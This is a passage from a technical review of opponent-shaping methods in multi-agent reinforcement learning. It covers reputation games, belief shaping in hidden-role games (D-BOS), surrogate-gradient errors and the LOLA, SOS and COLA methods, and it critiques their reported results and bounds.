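The main tasks have two peers with hand-written policies, with b = 10 and usually c = 1. Scores are average payoffs per meeting. Lin and colleagues compare them with the average the learner would earn if it and every cooperative peer always gave each other the full amount, and it gave nothing to unconditional defectors. With two cooperative peers, this reference is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, because the learner is the donor in half of its meetings. If one of the two always defects, the reference is 2.25.

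| What the learner trains | Peers | Score with true functions | Score with surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Two that follow Stern Judging | 3.25 (72%) | 2.81 (62%) |
| Ratings | A "proud" cooperator and a defector | 2.01 to 2.11 (89–94%) | 0.82 (66%) or 1.20 (96%), with c = 5 |
| Both | A "hybrid" cooperator and a defector | 2.24 (99%) | 2.225 (99%) |

In the donation task, the peers use a smooth version of Stern Judging. For a donation x to a recipient with reputation y, the donor's rating is

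½ [1 + tanh(5(x − ½)) · tanh(5(y − ½))]

From a donation of one half, giving more raises the rating by about 2.5 per unit if the recipient's reputation is 1, lowers it by the same amount if the reputation is 0, and has no effect if it is ½. The learner therefore has to give to recipients in good standing and refuse the rest. With true functions, all five runs learned to do so. With surrogates and a preliminary phase of random donations, seven of ten runs learned to do so and scored 3.06 on average. The other three learned to give every recipient the same amount and scored about 2.22. Lin and colleagues report that the surrogate runs reached 94% of the score with true functions, but that figure is based only on the successful runs, and it falls to 87% when all ten are included.

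In the rating task, the learner follows a fixed rule of donating in proportion to the recipient's reputation. The proud cooperator gives generously while its reputation is high. Rating the cooperator well therefore brings the learner more donations, and rating the defector badly keeps the learner from wasting donations on it. With true functions, the learner learned to rate the two differently in all 20 runs.

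The surrogate results for this task are harder to interpret. The cost of giving was higher, which lowers the reference to 1.25, and Lin and colleagues report two different scores for what appears to be the same five-run experiment, 0.82 (standard deviation 0.40) and 1.20 (standard deviation 0.05). Methods that learn from sampled returns scored between 0.66 and 0.76, so the advantage of the reciprocity gradient is either slight or large, depending on which score is used. These scores are for reputations that started at random values. When every reputation started at 0.5, the learner with surrogates scored only 0.43 and gave everyone the same rating.

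The joint task gives the clearest result. The hybrid cooperator donates

1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u = 10(½ · own reputation + ½ · recipient's reputation − ½)

If its own reputation and the recipient's are both 0.5, the hybrid cooperator donates 0.5. Raising either reputation to 0.7 raises the donation to 0.73, so the learner benefits from earning good ratings and from rating the cooperator well. With true functions, four of five runs learned to vary both donations and ratings. With surrogates, all 20 runs did, so replacing the true functions did not measurably hurt learning here. This is a favourable case for fitting, though. Lin and colleagues designed the cooperator because established rules did not require the learner to adapt both policies, and its donation is a smooth function of only two numbers.

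### Comparison with methods that use sampled returns

Lin and colleagues compared the reciprocity gradient with three actor-critic methods. These methods train a critic on sampled rewards and differentiate it with respect to the learner's own action, so no gradient passes through the peers. On the joint task, DPG, DDPG and TD3 reached 80%, 69% and 69% of the reference. The learner did not vary its donations or ratings in any of the ten runs of each method. TD3 did no better when it played as many real episodes as the reciprocity gradient.

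The descriptions of these constant policies conflict on whether the learner donates almost nothing or almost everything. The comparison may also depend partly on tuning. Lin and colleagues' own method, the reciprocity gradient, used a higher learning rate for ratings than for donations. The baselines used its donation rate, and Lin and colleagues mention no higher rate for the baselines' ratings.

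### Single meetings and larger populations

In the tasks so far, the same pair can meet repeatedly within an episode. Lin and colleagues also ran the joint task, with surrogates, on a schedule in which each agent gives to every other agent exactly once, so cooperation has to rely on reputation. The score fell from 98% of the reference to about 79%. The learner ended up giving everyone the same rating in all seven runs, though its donations still depended on reputation in six.

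The gradient for the rating policy was five times smaller under this schedule, possibly because of the order of play. The learner rates a peer just after receiving its donation. If the peer will never give to the learner again, a good rating comes too late to earn a larger donation. It can affect the learner's return only less directly, such as through the learner's own later donation to that peer. A constant rating may therefore reduce the learner's return only slightly, and the learner may be unable to reach the reference. This explanation fits the results for a learner that trained only its ratings, where the reciprocity gradient and DPG both reached 78% under the same schedule.

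Larger populations affect the three tasks differently. These experiments used one shared surrogate model, populations of 5 to 30 agents, and the best checkpoint from each run.

- In the joint task with about half the peers cooperating, scores ranged from 1.90 to 2.32. The reference here is 4.5 multiplied by the exact share of cooperators, and the scores amount to 95–98% of it. With about a fifth of the peers cooperating, they fall to 83–86%.
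- In the rating task with about half the peers cooperating, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, well below the 1.20 reported for three agents. A proud cooperator responds to the average of its ratings, and among 30 agents the learner supplies only one rating in 29.
- In the donation task, giving to everyone is close to optimal once there are five or more agents. The scores of 93–95% reported earlier therefore do not show that the learner could tell good standing from bad.

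### Exploitation, and peers outside the tests

The reciprocity gradient increases only the learner's own return, and the learner sometimes exploits its peers. Lin and colleagues tested it in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 3, mutual defection yields 1, and defecting against a cooperator yields 5. Against two Stern Judging peers, the learner averaged 3.62 a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, because it occasionally defected before its reputation reflected its defections.

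Against a proud cooperator and a defector, the learner averaged 2.47. Cooperating with the first and defecting against the second would average only 2, so the learner must have exploited the cooperator. The proud cooperator is easy to exploit because it responds only to its own reputation.

All the peers in these experiments followed fixed, hand-written rules, and in the donation game those rules were smooth. A rule with a hard cutoff, such as giving only to agents with a reputation above 0.5, has a slope of zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where the peer's behaviour jumps. A neural-network surrogate would smooth out the jump, but the donation experiments do not show whether the surrogate's slopes would still guide the learner well.

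The ratings were also public and the same for everyone, whereas real agents often hold private and conflicting opinions of each other. Lin and colleagues limit their claims to a single learner among fixed peers. They list self-play among three learners as an experiment but give no results for it.

### Gradients through an observer's beliefs

In hidden-role games, players try to infer each other's secret roles from their actions. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja's *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* presents D-BOS, which passes gradients through an observer's beliefs about the learner's role. The observer updates these beliefs during the game using a fixed rule.

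If an observer assigns probability b(z) to role z and then sees the learner take action a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(z) = b(z) π(a | o, z) / Σ_y b(y) π(a | o, y)

Here π(a | o, z) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a after observing o, and the sum runs over all roles. Suppose a spy would take the action with probability 0.6 and a loyal player with probability 0.2. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the action will assign probability 0.75 to the learner being a spy. The derivative of this belief with respect to the spy's log-probability for the action is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. At a belief of 0.99 the derivative would be about 0.01, so an observer who is almost certain is hard to influence.

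D-BOS chains k of these updates and feeds the resulting beliefs into a critic that estimates the learner's future return. It differentiates this estimate to get a correction, which it adds to the gradient of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The learner receives no separate reward for deception or honesty. If the critic estimates higher returns under a certain belief, the correction favours policies that would produce that belief.

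### The observer's assumed knowledge of the learner

D-BOS computes π(a | o, z) with the learner's own policy network, giving it each possible role as an input. It therefore assumes that the observing peer knows how the learner would play every role, and that this knowledge stays current as the learner trains. This reverses the usual access problem, because the peer needs access to the learner's policy.

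The correction depends entirely on this assumption. D-BOS holds the recorded actions fixed and differentiates their probabilities, so it measures how changing the policy would alter what those actions reveal. If spies took an action less often, seeing it would be weaker evidence of a spy. But an observer with fixed expectations of spies would draw the same conclusion from an action however the learner's policy changed, so the correct derivative for that observer is zero.

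The learner could still influence this observer by choosing different actions, and PPO can learn to do so from sampled returns. D-BOS's correction might even hinder this learning. Suppose the player in the example has only one alternative to the revealing action, which a spy takes with probability 0.4 and a loyal player with probability 0.8. If the learner is a spy and wants to avoid suspicion, the correction on its own pushes it slightly towards the revealing action, because the alternative becomes a better sign of loyalty the less often spies take it. An observer with fixed expectations would not adjust to this change, so it would only expose the learner more often.

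The observer may also see the game differently from the learner. In its simpler mode, D-BOS uses the learner's observation in place of the observer's estimate of what the learner can see. In the other mode, a separate network predicts a different view for each observer. That network is trained on the observers' actual private observations, so this mode needs the same access during training as LIAM does.

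### Experiments in hidden-role games

Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in three games. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, six agents with different roles move around a large map, and the learner's side tries to kill a general before another team rescues him. In a version of the Coin Game, one player is secretly either selfish or altruistic, and three others observe it. They compared D-BOS with PPO alone and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which rewards the learner at every step for hiding its role. Standard errors are in brackets.

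| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 (0.032) | 0.101 (0.042) | −4.96 (0.15) |
| BBM | 0.243 (0.098) | 0.047 (0.011) | −5.31 (0.29) |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.363 (0.110) | 0.185 (0.073) | −5.00 (0.25) |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 (0.088) | 0.205 (0.138) | −5.01 (0.20) |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 (0.039) | 0.066 (0.016) | −4.23 (0.85) |
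| D-BOS, k = 1, predicted views | 0.557 (0.048) | not reported | not reported |
| D-BOS, k = 3, predicted views | 0.507 (0.012) | not reported | not reported |

Only the versions with predicted views clearly beat PPO. Their win rates were between 0.49 and 0.65 in every run, compared with 0.29 to 0.40 for PPO, but there were only three runs of each. The simpler mode's gains are small relative to the standard errors. A longer chain of belief updates did not reliably help, and in Rescue-the-General the win rate at k = 5 was below PPO's. Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA or its successors, which they considered too computationally demanding to run in these games.

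All the agents trained together and shared one policy network, with the role as an input. This made the assumption that observers know how the learner plays each role more plausible than it would be for independently built agents. Sane and colleagues did not test D-BOS against opponents from outside the joint training, and they leave open whether its strategies would transfer to them.

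## How errors in the fitted model reach the gradient, and how to detect them

A surrogate can predict a peer's actions almost perfectly and still give the learner a gradient that points the wrong way. Fitting compares the surrogate's actions with the peer's, but the gradient depends on how those actions change with the learner's behaviour. The error in this rate of change can be large even when the error in the actions is small.

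### A close fit with the wrong slope

Suppose the learner donates an amount a between 0 and 1, which sets its reputation s equal to a. A peer then reads the reputation and donates to the learner. Each unit donated takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 2. The peer in fact donates 0.5 whatever the reputation, so the learner's return is 1 − a. The gradient of this return with respect to a is −1, so the learner should donate nothing.

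Now let the fitted surrogate be

0.5 + 0.01 sin(100s)

This surrogate is never off by more than 0.01, and its mean squared error is about 0.00005. But its slope is cos(100s), which varies between −1 and 1. The gradient computed through it is −1 + 2cos(100a), which reaches +1 where the true gradient is −1.

The computed gradient has the wrong sign over a third of the range. A learner that starts at a = 0.5 and takes small steps will climb to a false peak at about 0.51 and stay there, getting a reward of 0.49 when it could get 1. A smaller fitting error does not guarantee a more accurate slope, since 0.5 + 0.001 sin(1000s) has a tenth of the error but its slope is just as steep.

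Averaging over episodes helps only if the learner's reputation varies a lot between them. The ripple repeats every 0.063, so its slopes nearly cancel over a wider range of reputations.

### How curvature limits the error in slope

Fitted networks seldom ripple this fast, and a limit on curvature rules it out. Let E be the largest error in the surrogate's actions, and let K be the largest curvature of that error, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope can change. If the slope is wrong by d at some point, it takes a distance of at least d/K for the slope error to fall to zero. Over that distance the error in actions changes by at least d²/2K. It can change by at most 2E in total, from −E to E, so

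d ≤ 2√(EK)

This is a form of Landau's inequality, and it holds if the range of inputs is wide enough to contain that distance. In the example, E is 0.01 and K is 100, so the slope could be wrong by up to 2. If K were below 6.25, the slope error would stay below 0.5 and the gradient could not change sign. Because of the square root, halving the limit on the slope error requires cutting the action error to a quarter.

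The designer can keep the surrogate's curvature low by choosing smooth activation functions and penalising large weights. (A ReLU network has no finite K, because its slope jumps wherever two of its straight pieces meet.) But K also depends on the peer's curvature, which is unknown.

Lin and colleagues use a smooth version of Stern Judging whose curvature in the donor's action reaches about 9.5. They checked their surrogates on a grid of inputs and found no error above 0.012. If this limit also holds between grid points, and the surrogate is no more curved than the rule, the surrogate's slope could still be wrong by up to 0.95, compared with a steepest true slope of about 2.5. The actual slope errors may have been much smaller, but the check on actions does not establish that.

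### Data from too narrow a range

Stern Judging also shows how poor coverage misleads a learner. Once the learner mostly helps recipients in good standing, nearly all its new data come from large donations to agents with high reputations, where ratings are close to 1 and almost flat. These data don't show that helping a recipient in bad standing earns a bad rating, so a surrogate fitted to them gives no reliable gradient towards refusing such recipients.

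Lin and colleagues tried several ways of collecting data when the learner trained only its donations:

| Source of the gradient | Runs that learned to vary donations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| True functions | 5 of 5 | 3.25 |
| Surrogates refitted during ordinary play | 1 of 3 | 2.56 |
| The same, with a little noise in the learner's actions | 0 of 3 | 2.71 |
| Surrogates fitted to random play, then frozen | 7 of 10 | 2.81 |

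For the last row, the learner took 800 fitting steps after its 100 random episodes. This version also had more action noise, a longer training run and a lower learning rate, so the table does not isolate the effect of the random episodes. Its average score is close to that of the version with a little noise, relative to the standard deviation of 0.42 between runs. The better evidence for exploring first is that most runs learned the right kind of policy, though there are only three runs to compare against.

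Random play does little harm in a simulator, but with real counterparts it could lose the learner money and damage its reputation. It also covers single decisions better than long histories. If a peer forgives only after ten cooperative rounds in a row, a learner that cooperates at random half the time has, at any point, a 1 in 1,024 chance of cooperating for the next ten rounds.

### Errors that multiply along a chain

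When influence passes through many responses, the gradient contains the product of their slopes. If the true slope is 1 at each of 50 steps and the surrogate's is 1.05, the surrogate's product is about 11.5 instead of 1. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that designers typically train models to minimise one-step prediction errors, which compound when the model runs on its own predictions.

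One remedy is to backpropagate through the learned model for only a limited number of steps and use a Q-function to estimate the remaining return, as *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) does. This avoids the instability of backpropagating through many steps, but the Q-function must then capture any influence on peers whose benefit comes later.

Errors matter less if each step shrinks the derivative, which Lin and colleagues claim happens in their donation game. They bound the gradient's bias by the largest model error along the rollout, multiplied by 0.25 for each hop. A hop is one agent's reputation affecting another's through a donation and its rating. The factor of 0.25 is the maximum slope of the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which the agents' networks use for their outputs.

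The claim fails for the hybrid cooperator, one of their own peers. Its donation is a sigmoid of u, and u rises by 5 for each unit of either reputation. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the donation's slope reaches 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. In the same experiment, the peers rate donors by Simple Standing, a rule that gives a bad rating only for refusing a recipient in good standing. The slope of this rating with respect to the donation reaches about 2.5. Both slopes peak when the hybrid cooperator has a reputation of 0 and its recipient a reputation of 1, so one hop can multiply an effect by the product of the two slopes, about 3.1.

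If reputation is an average of m ratings, each new rating moves it by only 1/m as much, so the factor falls to 3.1/m, which is below 0.25 once m reaches 13. Influence can therefore grow early in an episode. It may fade later, but because of the averaging rather than the sigmoid. The bound also can't start from the largest error in actions. In the sine example, that error is 0.01, but the gradient from a single response is wrong by 2.

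### Virtual returns that are too high

In the Stern Judging experiment, the frozen surrogates' errors on the grid were tiny and averaged about zero, but virtual rollouts overestimated the learner's score by about 1.0 per meeting, roughly a third of what it actually earned. If the whole gap came from donations received, the simulated peers were giving about 0.2 too much each time, 17 times the largest error on the grid.

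Lin and colleagues suggest that the learner's play concentrates near the boundary between helping and refusing, where the surrogates' errors are small but mostly positive, and that these errors build up over about 50 meetings. Feedback between ratings and donations could amplify them. But the gap existed before the first policy update, when the learner had no such boundary to concentrate on. Another difference between the real and virtual episodes might also explain the gap, such as the noise added to the learner's actions during data collection.

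The gap stayed constant throughout training, so it may have done little harm, because adding a constant to the return doesn't change the gradient. Surrogates refitted during training overestimated the return by only 0.1 to 0.3. Refitting keeps a surrogate accurate where the learner already is, but in the Stern Judging task it rarely produced the right policy. An accurate virtual return is therefore weak evidence of an accurate gradient. In the sine example, the virtual return is always within 0.02 of the true one.

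Optimisation can also produce an overestimate even when the surrogate is right on average. The sine surrogate's error averages almost zero across all reputations, but at every false peak where a learner might stop, it overestimates the peer's donation by 0.0087, close to the maximum of 0.01. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This risk grows with the number of policy steps between refits.

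### A bound for belief-based shaping

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* includes a theorem that limits the error in its gradient when the learner misjudges what an observer thinks the learner can see. With n possible roles, and D-BOS looking ahead over k belief updates, the error in the gradient is at most

(22n − 18) · kL/b² · (kεG + Mδ)

- ε is the largest error in the log-probability of the learner's action, for any role and any step.
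- δ is the largest error in the estimated observation.
- b is the lowest probability that the beliefs ever give to a role.
- L limits how fast the critic's value, and the gradient of that value, change with the beliefs.
- G is the largest gradient of the learner's log-probabilities, and M limits how fast this gradient changes with the observation.

The theorem assumes that all these limits exist, that b is positive, and that the learner's estimate of the observer's beliefs is exactly right at the start of the look-ahead. The last assumption is reasonable at the start of a game, but later the estimate already contains errors from earlier updates. The theorem's "true" gradient also depends on D-BOS's assumptions about the observer, so the bound does not cover an observer who reasons differently.

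For a lookahead of k steps, the part of the bound due to likelihood errors grows in proportion to k², because there are k updates to differentiate through and the belief error can grow at each one. The part due to observation errors grows in proportion to k. Looking ahead five steps instead of one therefore multiplies the first part by 25 and the second by 5.

The bound is too loose to be numerically useful. With two roles, one step, b = 0.1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0, and L = G = 1, the theorem allows an error of 26. But under the same assumptions, neither gradient can have norm greater than 2, so they cannot differ by more than 4.

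Most of the looseness comes from dividing by b², and the division turns out to be unnecessary. Several Bayesian updates in a row give the same result as one update with all the log-likelihoods added together. With two roles, the derivative of the final belief p with respect to any of those log-likelihoods has size p(1 − p), which never exceeds a quarter. The proof splits this derivative into factors and bounds them separately, which leaves in a division by a belief that would otherwise cancel. Keeping the factors together gives a bound of

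kL(10kεG + 2Mδ)

for any number of roles, which is 0.1 in the example.

When an observer is nearly certain, the gradient is small, but there is no reason to expect a larger error. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* infers from the division by b² that the gradient is least reliable in this case, but the tighter bound does not support that inference.

The paper also attributes D-BOS's low win rate in Rescue-the-General at k = 5 to errors growing with k. That is possible, but an upper bound shows only how large the error could become. In the Coin Game, the average return was highest at k = 5.

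### Peers with hard thresholds

If a peer uses a hard cutoff, such as giving 1 when the learner's reputation is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, the learner would get the wrong gradient even from the peer's true function.

Suppose the learner's reputation is its donation plus random noise that spreads it evenly over a range 0.5 wide, which includes the threshold. Raising the donation by 0.01 makes the peer 2 percentage points more likely to give, so the slope of the expected response is 2. With the payoffs of the sine example, the learner's gradient is −1 + 2 × 2 = +3. Backpropagating through the true rule would give −1, because the rule's slope is zero in every sampled episode.

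A smooth surrogate can give a better gradient than the true function. Suppose the surrogate rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, and 2% of episodes fall within that width. Its slope is 100 in those episodes, so the average slope is 2, which is correct, but the slope in a single episode has a standard deviation of 14. A gentler rise would reduce this noise but fit the peer's actions less well near the threshold.

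Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, for decisions such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times. A small change in the predictions usually leaves the best route unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They sample the predictions at random, which smooths the average decision, and combine two gradient estimates. One is a policy-gradient estimate from real costs, which is unbiased but noisy. The other is computed through a fitted model of the costs, which makes it less noisy but biased while the model is poor. The combination had lower average regret than the contextual-bandit methods they compared it with on all four test problems.

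A learner facing peers with thresholds could combine gradients in the same way, although Benslimane and colleagues did not study other agents. The sampled part needs no slopes from the peer, so it would still push the learner somewhat towards the right answer even where the surrogate is wrong. However, it would also bring back the noise that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

### Training a model for the gradient it will supply

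Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment, has had a similar problem for years. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem "objective mismatch" because designers train a model to predict well but then use it to choose actions. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood of one-step predictions did not always correlate with control performance. A model can be accurate overall and still too inaccurate in the few places that matter for the task. The paper proposed giving some training data more weight than the rest.

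*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) fits the model so that the policy gradient computed from it is close to the one the true dynamics would give. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return, so that improving either one raises the bound. Applied to a surrogate of a peer, the first approach would penalise errors in the slopes that describe how the learner influences the peer. The learner cannot observe those slopes, so it would have to estimate them by varying its own behaviour.

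Another approach uses the model only to compute derivatives. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) distinguishes between differentiating the model along its own predicted trajectories and differentiating it along real ones. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (2023) backpropagates along the real trajectory using derivatives from an approximate physics model. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) takes trajectories from a high-fidelity simulator and derivatives from a learned model, which reduces the build-up of errors.

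With peers, this would mean replaying their recorded actions and using the surrogates only for slopes. The rollout then couldn't drift into situations that never occurred. But the recorded actions are responses to the learner's old policy, so the learner would need new episodes after every few updates, losing much of the saving from virtual rollouts. Replaying actions also wouldn't help in the sine example, where the slope is wrong even at reputations the learner actually had.

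### Checks to run before trusting the gradient

The easiest first check is to compare the real return with the virtual return under the same policy. Lin and colleagues track both during training and base their claims on the real one. A gap means the virtual rollout is wrong somewhere, but a constant gap may be harmless. A more useful test, inferred from their results rather than reported by them, is to check whether the improvement that the surrogates predict for a policy update also appears in real play. If the virtual return keeps rising while the real one stays flat, the learner is probably exploiting the surrogates' errors.

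The next check is to measure the surrogate's error on data kept out of the fitting. Lin and colleagues did this on an evenly spaced grid of 32 × 32 inputs, which requires the peer's true output at inputs the tester chooses. An outsider can use only real meetings it has set aside. It should measure error separately in rare situations and in those the learner's next updates will make more common, because an average over ordinary play can hide large errors there. This recommendation is again an inference, based on the Stern Judging failure.

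To measure slopes, which neither of these checks does, the learner has to deliberately change its own behaviour and compare the peer's response with the surrogate's prediction. *Physical Derivatives* (2022) takes a similar approach in control. It perturbs a controller, records how the system's path changes, and measures the angle between the true and predicted directional derivatives. It is an inference that the same method applies to peers.

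Suppose the learner donates 0.1 more than usual in a random half of its episodes, and the peer's average donation varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.2. A surrogate with a slope of 1 implies that the peer will give 0.1 more in those episodes. With 256 episodes, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.025, which is small enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0. Testing a change half as large with the same relative precision takes four times as many episodes. Choosing the episodes at random matters if the peer is learning, because its behaviour may drift during the test.

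The learner should compare the measured response with the surrogate's derivative, because the derivative enters the gradient. If it instead used the sine surrogate to predict the effect of the whole change of 0.1, the prediction would be within 0.02 of the truth and the surrogate would pass. A large difference between a surrogate's derivative and its own response to a modest change is a warning sign, and the learner can check for it without new data.

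Another check is to fit several surrogates from different starting weights and different samples of the data, then see whether their slopes imply the same direction of update. None of the work described here uses this check on models of peers, so its usefulness here is also an inference. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a slope above 0.5 favours giving more. Slopes of 0.7 and 0.9 therefore agree on the direction, while slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 do not. Disagreement shows where the data leave the slope undetermined. Agreement is less informative, because all the surrogates may lack the same input or have learned from the same narrow range of play.

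The most demanding check compares the surrogates with the true functions, in a simulation with practice peers whose functions the designer knows. The designer runs the whole procedure twice, once with each. Lin and colleagues compare final scores in this way, as Foerster and colleagues did for LOLA and Zhao and colleagues for POLA. Comparing the angle and length of the two gradients at the same policy would locate the fault more precisely, though this extension is an inference. Running the same virtual episodes with the true functions would also show whether the surrogates caused the overestimate of 1.0. For peers with hard thresholds, the reference should be the measured change in average return, because the derivative of the true function is misleading. The check requires known functions, so a learner that meets an unfamiliar peer still has to measure how that peer responds.

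## When the other agent learns differently from what was assumed

A learner can know a peer's current policy exactly and still mispredict the next one. LOLA forecasts the peer's step as η∇₂V₂, so besides the policy it needs the peer's learning rate, learning rule and objective. An error in any of these can reverse the learner's own update. In the favour game, for example, agent 1 had the wrong objective for agent 2 and lowered x when it underestimated how much agent 2 valued a returned favour.

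### A wrong look-ahead rate

In the favour game at x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, the LOLA gradient for x is −0.5 + 8.4η, where η is the look-ahead rate, so it changes sign at η of about 0.06. Suppose agent 1 assumes a rate of 0.1 but agent 2 learns at 0.03. Agent 1 computes a gradient of +0.34 and returns more favours, but the gradient at the true rate is −0.25. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers agent 1's return after agent 2's next step from 1.366 to 1.342, whereas it would have raised that return at the assumed rate.

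Agent 1 has moved the wrong way by LOLA's own objective, which looks one step ahead, but the mistake earns it more in the long run. If both agents take small enough steps, they converge to x = 1/3 and y = 8η, where η is the rate that agent 1 assumes. Agent 2's actual rate affects only how they get there. Agent 1 ends up earning 2.13 if it assumes the wrong rate of 0.1, and 0.64 if it assumes the correct rate of 0.03. A slow peer keeps responding for many steps, which a one-step forecast leaves out, and inflating the assumed rate partly makes up for the omission. Lauffer and colleagues inflated the rate tenfold for this reason.

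Inflating the assumed learning rate too far reduces agent 1's earnings. At an assumed rate of 0.125, agent 2 offers every favour and agent 1 earns 2.67. Above that, agent 1 returns more favours than it needs to, and its earnings fall to 2. The best look-ahead rate is therefore a poor estimate of how fast the peer learns, and a learner that measured the peer's rate correctly could still do badly by using it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues found that every method they compared settled on mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03.

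### Two LOLA agents on a tandem

When two LOLA agents meet, each has the other's learning rule wrong, because each treats the other as a naive learner. Letcher and colleagues built a small game to show what this can cost. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each rider minimises a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

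L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the second term rewards each for pedalling forwards. If s = x + y, the mean of the two losses is s² − s.

Each naive rider has a gradient of 2s − 2, so they settle at s = 1 with a mean loss of 0. For LOLA as published, without the anticipation term, the gradient is 2s − 2 − 4ηs, which is zero at s = 1/(1 − 2η). At a look-ahead rate of η = 0.1, the riders settle at s = 1.25 with a mean loss of 0.3125.

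At that point each rider's own gradient is 0.5, so easing off would lower its loss. But each predicts that pushing one unit harder will make the other ease off by 0.2. Each unit the other eases off lowers a rider's loss by 2.5, so the predicted gain from pushing harder is also 0.5, which cancels the gain from easing off. But neither rider eases off, because both make the same calculation. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". It gets worse as the look-ahead rate rises, and the resting point goes to infinity as the rate approaches 0.5.

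The paper's own experiments kept the anticipation term, which moves the resting point to s = 4/3 and the mean loss to 4/9. LOLA's losses averaged 4/9 over 300 runs, matching that value.

Against a rider who really is naive, the same prediction is correct and greatly benefits the LOLA rider. With equal learning rates and a look-ahead rate of 0.1, s settles at about 1.11, but x keeps rising and y keeps falling, so the LOLA rider's loss falls without limit and the naive rider's grows without limit. Each rider therefore does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, but both do worse when both use it than when neither does, which makes the choice of learning rule itself a prisoner's dilemma.

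### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), still assumes a naive peer but limits the harm this assumption can cause. Let g₀ be the policy-prediction update (the naive gradient plus the anticipation term) and let h be the shaping term, both vectors covering all the agents' parameters. SOS uses the update g₀ + p·h and recalculates p at every step as the smaller of two numbers.

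- The first, p₁, is 1 unless h points against g₀. If it does, p₁ = min(1, a|g₀|²/|h·g₀|), so the shaping term can cancel at most a fraction a of g₀.
- The second, p₂, is 1 unless the agents' combined naive gradient is shorter than a threshold b. Below the threshold, p₂ is the square of that gradient's length, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

The designer can choose any a and b between 0 and 1. On the tandem at s = 4/3, with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, g₀ and h cancel exactly, so LOLA stops there. SOS sets p to 0.5, so half of g₀ remains and the riders ease off. As s approaches 1, p falls to zero. In the 300 runs, SOS always reached the right equilibria, with a mean loss of 0.

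The guarantees concern stable fixed points, the multi-agent counterpart of local minima. At such a point every agent's naive gradient is zero and the game's matrix of second derivatives is positive semidefinite. For small enough learning rates, Letcher and colleagues proved three things about SOS:

1. If it converges, it converges to a point where all the naive gradients are zero.
2. It converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one.
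3. From a random start, it almost surely avoids strict saddles, points where the gradients vanish but some small push leads away.

The second result holds only if the matrix of second derivatives is invertible. In the tandem game, it is not invertible because the equilibria form a line. The proof therefore does not cover the game that motivated the method, though the experiment does.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) doesn't help much with an unfamiliar agent. Its formula for p, the weight on the shaping term, combines the gradients of all the agents, so each agent has to know everyone's losses and parameters. Its theorems describe games in which every agent uses SOS, and the method doesn't correct wrong predictions of another agent's update.

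### Consistent LOLA

Another response is to correct the agent's forecast of how its peer will learn. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its peer uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that its peer is second-order, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, then in the limit each agent's assumption about how the other learns is correct.

Higher-order LOLA updates do not always converge as the order increases. Willi and colleagues show that in the tandem game, with a look-ahead rate of 1, each rider's order-n update is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), where s is the riders' combined effort. At the naive equilibrium, where s = 1, a naive rider does not change its effort, a LOLA rider pushes 4 units harder, a second-order rider 12 and a third-order rider 28.

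Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the sequence and looks for the end point directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be functions that take both agents' parameters and return each agent's update. They are consistent at look-ahead rate α if, for all parameters,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)

Each agent then shapes the update that the other will actually make. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. It samples pairs of parameters from a chosen region, measures how far the two sides of each equation differ, and adjusts the networks to shrink the difference. This requires no derivatives higher than second order. COLA uses the networks to train the agents' policies only after the networks have converged.

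In the tandem game at a look-ahead rate of 1, the squared inconsistency was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA. COLA was less consistent in the prisoner's dilemma. At a rate of 1, its inconsistency was 1.06, against 381 for fourth-order LOLA, but at a rate of 0.03 it was 0.16, compared with only 0.002 for ordinary LOLA. When look-ahead steps are small, a naive learner and a LOLA learner barely differ, so LOLA's assumption that the other agent is naive is nearly right, and the fitting error of COLA's networks is larger than the error from that assumption.

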